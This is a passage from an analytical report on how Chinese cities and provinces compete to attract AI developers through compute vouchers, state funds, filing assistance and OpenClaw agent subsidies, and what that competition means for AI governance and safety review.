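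MiniMax and StepFun are among the cluster's more than 500 companies. Both existed before it opened in August 2023, so it may have helped them grow, but it cannot be the reason they started in Shanghai.

Talent is a large part of Beijing's appeal. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University, and one of its spokesmen credited the city's universities and talent, along with its support for compute and data. He was speaking on an official press tour, however, and had reason to praise the city. The central government's Ministry of Education oversees both Tsinghua and Zhejiang University, where DeepSeek's founder studied. Much of Beijing and Hangzhou's advantage in talent therefore comes from decades of central policy.

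State capital gives local governments more direct influence. A public fund can often wait longer for a return than a private one, which suits companies that must spend heavily on a model before it earns anything. Zhipu and StepFun both took state money. Zhipu's case also supports the argument for competition, because in March 2025 the Beijing-based company raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors that included Hangzhou's state funds. A developer that can approach several governments is more likely to find one that will take the risk.

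It is harder to know whether these companies would have managed without public money. Beijing officials say their fund drew more than 40 billion yuan of private capital, but some of those investors would probably have put money in without it.

Shared compute seems to have mattered less for building frontier models. A public computing company in Zhejiang runs a 13-EFLOPS cluster, which one of its managers said could train two of DeepSeek's latest models at once (Zhejiang Daily, *浙江聚力打造人工智能创新发展高地*, 2026). The company also runs Hangzhou's compute marketplace, which has served nearly 100 smaller companies and handled more than 200 million yuan in transactions. Many smaller companies need less than 0.01 EFLOPS each, so they are adapting or running models rather than training the largest ones.

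Hangzhou's early start may have mattered more than its recent subsidies. The city had an AI policy before the national plan of 2017, and Nesta cites a ranking of Chinese cities by computing power that put Hangzhou first. But Alibaba had been building its cloud business there since 2009, so Hangzhou's rank may be due more to Alibaba than to the city government. Nesta also cites an estimate that Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen had more than 70 per cent of China's AI companies at about the same time.

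### The case against

Zhejiang's 2025 package cannot explain DeepSeek's breakthrough. The company released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, in January 2025, four months before the package took effect. Hangzhou's measures were five months old by then, but DeepSeek had been developing models since 2023. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had already built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips.

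Lan Jianping, deputy head of Zhejiang's development planning institute, has a similar view of the province's role. He told Zhejiang Daily that the "six little dragons", a group of Hangzhou start-ups that includes DeepSeek, were a spontaneous breakthrough by companies. He contrasted them with the government's more systematic work under "AI Plus". His account is more credible because an official at a provincial institute has little reason to play down the province's part.

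The supply of chips limits developers in every city. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have partly avoided the restrictions by renting computing power abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

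On the same day, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that changes in compute policy around the world might lead the company to lower its long-term goals for building data centres. He expected its cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45 per cent next year, compared with 53 per cent in the latest quarter.

A voucher makes compute cheaper for the company that receives it, but it does not create more chips. If suppliers cannot expand, vouchers partly determine which companies get the existing compute and may push up its price. In the longer run, public demand could help Chinese chipmakers expand, and Zhejiang's higher subsidies for domestic compute may contribute. Export controls apply to all four places, so they cannot explain why one has stronger developers than another.

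The benefits of local policy did not necessarily come from competition between cities. A single national programme could also have paid for compute and research. Competition could add a choice of backers, as in Zhipu's case, and pressure on officials to treat companies well, but the evidence for either effect is still limited to a few individual cases.

### Moves, targets and idle capacity

Some of a city's gains come at another city's expense. The video start-up that moved from Shanghai to Hangzhou's Binjiang district in August 2026 had looked at other cities first, and its co-founder told Meng and colleagues that Binjiang offered the most considerate compute support. The move brought Hangzhou an eight-person company but did not add to the number of companies in China. The subsidy may still have had some national benefit, since the co-founder said it made experiments cheaper.

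He also mentioned nearby customers and suppliers, so the subsidy was not the only reason for the move. The other founder Meng and colleagues interviewed had moved to Binjiang at the start of the year, before the district announced its subsidy, because he wanted to be near other technology companies. Both accounts are success stories from a city newspaper, so they are not evidence of how common either motive is.

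A subsidy gives a local government less of an advantage as other places copy it. Liaoning, a north-eastern province with no leading model developer, began offering compute vouchers in October 2026, at the usual maximum rate of 30 per cent (Yicai, *辽宁省算力券政策落地*, 2026). When every government pays the same, companies have less reason to move, and the vouchers become a general subsidy for compute.

Competition may also encourage governments to announce more compute than they need. Guangdong's new plan calls for more than 2,500 EFLOPS by 2030 and, if possible, 4,000 (第一财经, *广东：到2028年智算规模突破1000 EFlops（FP16），全省数据中心绿电使用占比超80%*, 2026). The whole country had 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026 (周 and 赵, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, 2026). Beijing's E-Town alone aims for 100 EFLOPS by 2030 (北京青年报, *北京经开区智算规模将达到10万P*, 2026), more than the whole city seems to have had in the middle of 2026.

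These targets may be realistic. China's AI compute grew by 146 per cent in the year to September, and Shanghai's 2027 target turned out to be too low. Zhejiang has set a more cautious target of 450 EFLOPS for 2030, less than two and a half times its current capacity. The greater risk is that governments will meet their targets with facilities that few developers want to use.

There are signs that this has already happened. According to Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026), regions mostly built computing facilities for themselves and created many "compute islands" with different standards. A manager at a company that helps run a national computing network said the network's centres had used less than half their capacity before they began to share work, and now ran at full load. He had an interest in reporting a good result.

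Nationally, 71.4 per cent of data-centre racks held equipment at the end of June 2026. The share left empty, more than a quarter, is only a rough sign of waste, because some chips in occupied racks may be idle and some owners of empty racks may be unable to buy the chips to fill them.

### Separating cause from coincidence

Records of individual voucher applications would help most. Governments could publish who applied, who received money and how much compute each company used before and after. Researchers could then compare companies just above and just below an eligibility threshold, such as Shenzhen's minimum yearly bill of 500,000 yuan. These companies should be otherwise similar, so a later difference in their compute use or products would probably come from the voucher. The test would fail if companies had inflated their bills to qualify.

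Xihu announced its compute vouchers in March 2025, a year before Binjiang announced its subsidy for one-person companies. A researcher could also check whether start-ups in Xihu began to grow faster than similar ones in Binjiang during that year, and whether the gap narrowed after Binjiang announced its subsidy. Registration records would show how much of the growth came from companies that had moved from elsewhere.

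There are too few frontier developers for such statistics. It would be more useful to trace the history of particular models, including who owned the chips for each training run, who paid for them, and when public money arrived. If StepFun or Zhipu could not have afforded a major training run without a state investor, that would be strong evidence that local policy helped. To credit competition as well, a researcher would need to show that a rival government's offer changed the terms, or that one government provided support after another had refused.

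## How does local competition affect the way AI is governed?

Chinese local governments compete more on how quickly and cheaply companies can comply with national AI rules than on the rules themselves. The national internet regulator makes the final decision on filings. Local officials both help companies apply and supervise them afterwards, and many also want to report a high number of approvals.

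### How filing works

Article 17 of the national rules requires providers to assess the safety of any service offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people, and to file its algorithm, as the lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. The filing requirement dates from August 2023 and is broad enough to cover most chatbots.

The company first tests its own service against a national standard in force since November 2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). Under its predecessor, from February 2024, companies needed at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of sampled answers had to be acceptable. Most of the risks concerned content, such as banned political statements, discrimination and breaches of privacy.

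The company then sends its documents to the provincial internet office. For the algorithm, these include a signed undertaking, a description of how the company manages safety and a self-assessment, according to Guangzhou's official guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. For the service, the company also submits its test questions and a list of blocked keywords.

The provincial office reviews the application and passes it to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which makes the final decision and publishes a filing number. In Guangdong, a government-backed safety laboratory runs a test system with about a million questions. It is used for companies' self-checks, filing verification and inspections after launch, according to 南方+'s *广东：已备案195款大模型，位居全国前列* (2026).

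An app that calls a model someone else has filed only needs to be registered, which the local internet office handles itself. By 31 October 2026, China had 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

### What the counts measure

| Place | Filed services | Date in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing | 325 | 28 October |
| Guangdong, including Shenzhen | 266 | 4 December |
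| Shanghai | More than 200 | October |
| Zhejiang | 90 | July |
| Shenzhen | At most 70 | End of June |

Beijing's figure comes from 京报网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The city had 319 registered models a month earlier, according to 孙 and 张's *北京：319款大模型完成备案，AI推动多行业较快增长* (2026). Guangdong's total comes from 邹's *广东备案大模型数量达266款，位居全国第二* (2026), and Shanghai's comes from the city official whom 东方财富网 quoted on computing capacity.

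Shenzhen had at most 70 filed models at the end of June. *稳居全国前列！广东已有164款备案大模型* (黎, 2026) reports that Guangdong had 164, of which 94 were in Guangzhou, the provincial capital. The remaining 70 include those in Shenzhen and all the province's other cities.

Beijing's lead is shrinking. In January the Beijing Municipal Government advertised a 30 per cent share of the national total in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026). By the end of October the city's share was about 26 per cent.

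Counts of filed models do not measure quality, because a narrow model counts as much as a frontier model. In July Beijing had 259 filed models and Zhejiang had 90, but Zhejiang's included Qwen and DeepSeek, which Zhejiang Daily named as the province's leaders. More than 90 per cent of Guangdong's filed models are for particular industries, according to *场景够密，服务够近！备案大模型企业何以扎根广东* (南都大数据研究院, 2026). One answers shipbuilders' technical questions, and another generates music in response to brain signals.

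The counts are also a poor measure of safety. A filing means that a service once passed a review, mainly of its content. The national regulator's notices do not include scores or the number of applications it refused, so a rising total could reflect more companies, better preparation or easier approval.

### Officials who both help and supervise

Beijing's internet office, which supervises AI companies, has set up four "service stations" to help them, in Haidian, Mentougou, Chaoyang and E-Town. The stations explain the rules, coach applicants and do a first check of their papers for free. Li Degang, the office's deputy director, said this had greatly reduced the time and cost of filing, according to 北京发布's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底* (2026). In February the city had credited one-on-one guidance with cutting the average time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of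 filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

Li also announced a trial that would let the stations register AI products. The city would spot-check the products they reviewed and judge each station every year on both the number of registrations and the quality of the products.

Guangdong and Shanghai also combine the two roles. The Guangdong laboratory aims to lower companies' compliance costs and has a service station in Shenzhen's Futian district. At the laboratory's own event, Xiao Shaoping, who heads technology governance and safety at the Shenzhen robot maker UBTech, told 南都大数据研究院 that the province had turned filing from a regulatory procedure into a public service. In Shanghai, the internet office and four other bodies issued an industrial policy for large models, 上海市经济信息化委's *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023‑2025年）* (2023). It promised companies regular contact and help with safety assessments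 and filing.

Some districts pay companies whose AI models or services pass the government filing process. Longgang's AI measures offer up to 500,000 yuan for each filed model, up to 2 million yuan per company a year. The draft for Beijing's sub-centre proposed up to 1 million yuan for a newly filed service, provided it worked well in use.

These arrangements could pressure officials to approve weak applications. An office that advertises its total approvals has a reason to avoid refusals, and a reviewer who has coached a company for weeks may find it hard to judge its application impartially. The rewards also give companies a reason to split one product into several models, though the yearly limits reduce the gain.

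There are also good arguments for the arrangements. A small company may not know how to test a model, and an expert who finds a fault before launch improves safety more than one who rejects a badly written form. Payment may also bring in companies that would otherwise ignore the rules. Neither the coach nor the district that pays the reward makes the final decision on a filing.

The national check does not cover registrations. If Beijing's trial goes ahead, the same station could coach a company, review its product, register it and count the registration towards the station's yearly assessment. The spot checks would be the main safeguard, and how well they work would depend on how many products the city examines and whether a station loses more from a failed check than it gains from a registration.

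Local regulators act against companies after their products launch. In the first phase of a national campaign in 2026, Beijing's internet office removed or penalised 57 apps and 2,337 accounts. Nationally, regulators dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly review, *人工智能月刊* (2026). These totals do not show whether officials treated local companies more gently than those from elsewhere.

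### Local laws and severe risks

Shanghai and Shenzhen both passed laws to promote the AI industry in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Shanghai's law provides for a list of high-risk products that need a compliance review, and relies on disclosure and later checks for other products. It also lets city departments draw up a list of minor violations that they will not punish. Shenzhen's law allows trials of low-risk products that have no Chinese standard yet if they meet advanced international standards. Both laws give officials some room to be lenient, mainly where they consider the risk small.

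Zhejiang has relied on its 2020 regulation on the broader digital economy. Its capital, Hangzhou, published a draft AI promotion law for comment in July 2026, nearly four years after Shanghai and Shenzhen adopted their AI regulations. Beijing's municipal legislature has regulated related fields through a digital economy law, in force since 2023, and an autonomous vehicle law, in force since 2025. The central planning agency said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on a national AI law, which could override local differences.

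Safety takes up little of the local policies that promise money:

- Shanghai's 2023 measures devote two of 11 items to it. One sets up a centre to test models for performance, safety, ethics and compatibility, and the other provides the help with filing. A third item asks state organisations to prefer models that have been through testing, which gives developers a commercial reason to submit to it.
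- The Beijing sub-centre's draft mentions safety governance in one of 20 articles, as one of several kinds of platform that could receive up to 500,000 yuan. That is half the maximum reward for filing a service.
- The city of Beijing's July 2026 measures on AI agents have four headings, none of them safety, in the summary by the Beijing Municipal Government. The internet office spoke about supervision when the city launched them.
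- Shenzhen's action plan for 2025–2026 includes more trustworthy and reliable models in a long list of research goals. Longgang's measures support model testing but do not mention safety. The only risk they refer to is financial, in a clause asking investors to tolerate more of it.

Zhejiang's provincial newspaper, in its accounts of the AI programme, treats safety mainly as a matter of data protection. The Shanghai, Longgang and sub-centre texts contain nothing on severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its operators' control.

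This doesn't necessarily show indifference, because a subsidy policy is a list of payments and national rules impose most of the binding duties. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) traces those rules from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to humanlike AI companions in 2026. When the rules on companions took effect in July, Guangdong's internet office drew up local steps to carry them out. The province's laboratory also plans to assess the safety of AI agents between 2026 and 2028. Even so, local governments publish targets for compute, revenue and adoption, and an official could meet all of them while neglecting tests for severe risks.

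### The race to subsidise OpenClaw

In March 2026, district governments announced support for OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, even though regulators were already warning about the risk of giving it access to personal data, according to Reuters' *China Tech Hubs Fund Super-Efficient One-Person Companies Using OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). OpenClaw needs that access for tasks such as booking flights and organising email on a user's behalf.

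Longgang moved first, with ten draft measures on 7 March. It encouraged platforms to install OpenClaw free of charge and offered up to 2 million yuan to companies that contributed important code or built industrial tools, according to Yicai's *China’s Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity*. It also offered up to 10 million yuan to one-person companies. Fortune (2026) called this a grant, while Caixin Global (2026) called it seed funding, which usually gives the investor a stake.

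Wuxi's high-tech zone, near Shanghai, followed on 9 March with up to 5 million yuan for uses in robotics and industry. A day later Hefei's high-tech zone offered up to 10 million yuan per project, according to Jiemian's *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom*. Districts in Changshu, Nanjing and Hangzhou soon did the same. *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026) found the six packages nearly identical and noted that Beijing and Shanghai offered no incentives specific to OpenClaw. Shanghai did promote the software through a developer contest.

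Central agencies had repeatedly warned of security risks by the time Longgang held an OpenClaw conference on 14 March. Engineers from the Beijing developer Moonshot installed the software for visitors, according to KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*. Government agencies and state-owned companies had reportedly been warned not to install it on work devices, according to China Policy's *China’s OpenClaw boom*. China Policy's analysts thought the central government was tacitly allowing local experiments. Shenzhen officials were also using a similar agent, known as "Government Lobster", in their offices. Shenzhen Government Online said the agent ran on a government network with existing cloud security.

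The race shows that district officials will promote a product before national agencies are satisfied that it is safe. They offered money, compute and free installation rather than exemptions from security rules, so the race is not evidence that they lowered any standard. Free help from an engineer might have prevented some mistakes by inexperienced users, but the subsidies also brought in users who might otherwise have waited.

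The consultancy Sinolytics argued that the use of compute is becoming a measure of districts' performance, which, if true, gave them a further reason to hurry. The enthusiasm had faded by September, when the United States had more copies of OpenClaw running than China (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*).

### Central limits and local trials

The State Council's main legal tool against subsidy races is its regulation on fair competition review, which took effect in August 2024. Local governments must check new policies for clauses that favour particular companies, exclude outsiders or give selective subsidies without a basis in national law. Some AI subsidies look questionable on these grounds. For example, Shenzhen's training voucher excludes suppliers from outside the city, and Binjiang's credit can be used only with Alibaba Cloud.

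The system's weakness is that local governments largely review themselves. Either the department that drafts a policy or the market regulator at the same level of government checks it. A plan that Shanghai's planning commission issued in August 2026 promises to give compute subsidies "in accordance with laws and regulations", but also to promote all three kinds of voucher, 第一财经 reported. The city evidently does not think the rules make vouchers unlawful.

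National leaders have also warned against duplicated investment. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. A month later Zhang Kailin of the planning agency said the government would discourage disorderly competition in AI and have regions build on their own strengths. Such warnings can influence which projects receive central money or approval, but they do not limit what a city may spend. Guangdong province and Beijing's E-Town have since announced some of the largest computing targets in the country.

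The central government has reason to leave room for local initiative, because it can watch several cities try a policy and then adopt the version that seems to work. Provinces do the same with their cities. On 28 October 2026 Zhejiang's government authorised Hangzhou, Ningbo, Wenzhou and Jiaxing to run pilots for one-person AI companies. According to Zhejiang Daily, these companies struggle to find orders, pay for compute and models, and comply with data-security rules.

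Zhejiang's pilots began months after Shenzhen and Binjiang had started their own programmes, which is late for an experiment. The province could still learn from the pilots by comparing the four pilot cities with its other seven, although the four include its three largest economies and would probably do better even without the pilots. It would also need to record failures and data breaches as well as the number of companies founded.

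Chinese AI governance is only partly experimental. Local governments try out services and subsidies, but they copy one another so quickly that there is little variation to learn from, and they mostly publish successes.

There is also no good evidence that local governments compete for AI companies by relaxing rules. That would require governments that can relax a standard and companies that move in response. Cities cannot relax the national standard for filing, and the founders who explained their moves to Binjiang cited compute, customers and neighbours, not regulation. Local officials have more freedom over registrations, inspections and minor penalties, so leniency is more likely in those areas. Refusal rates and spot-check results for each province would help detect it, especially if companies that failed in one place later passed in another.
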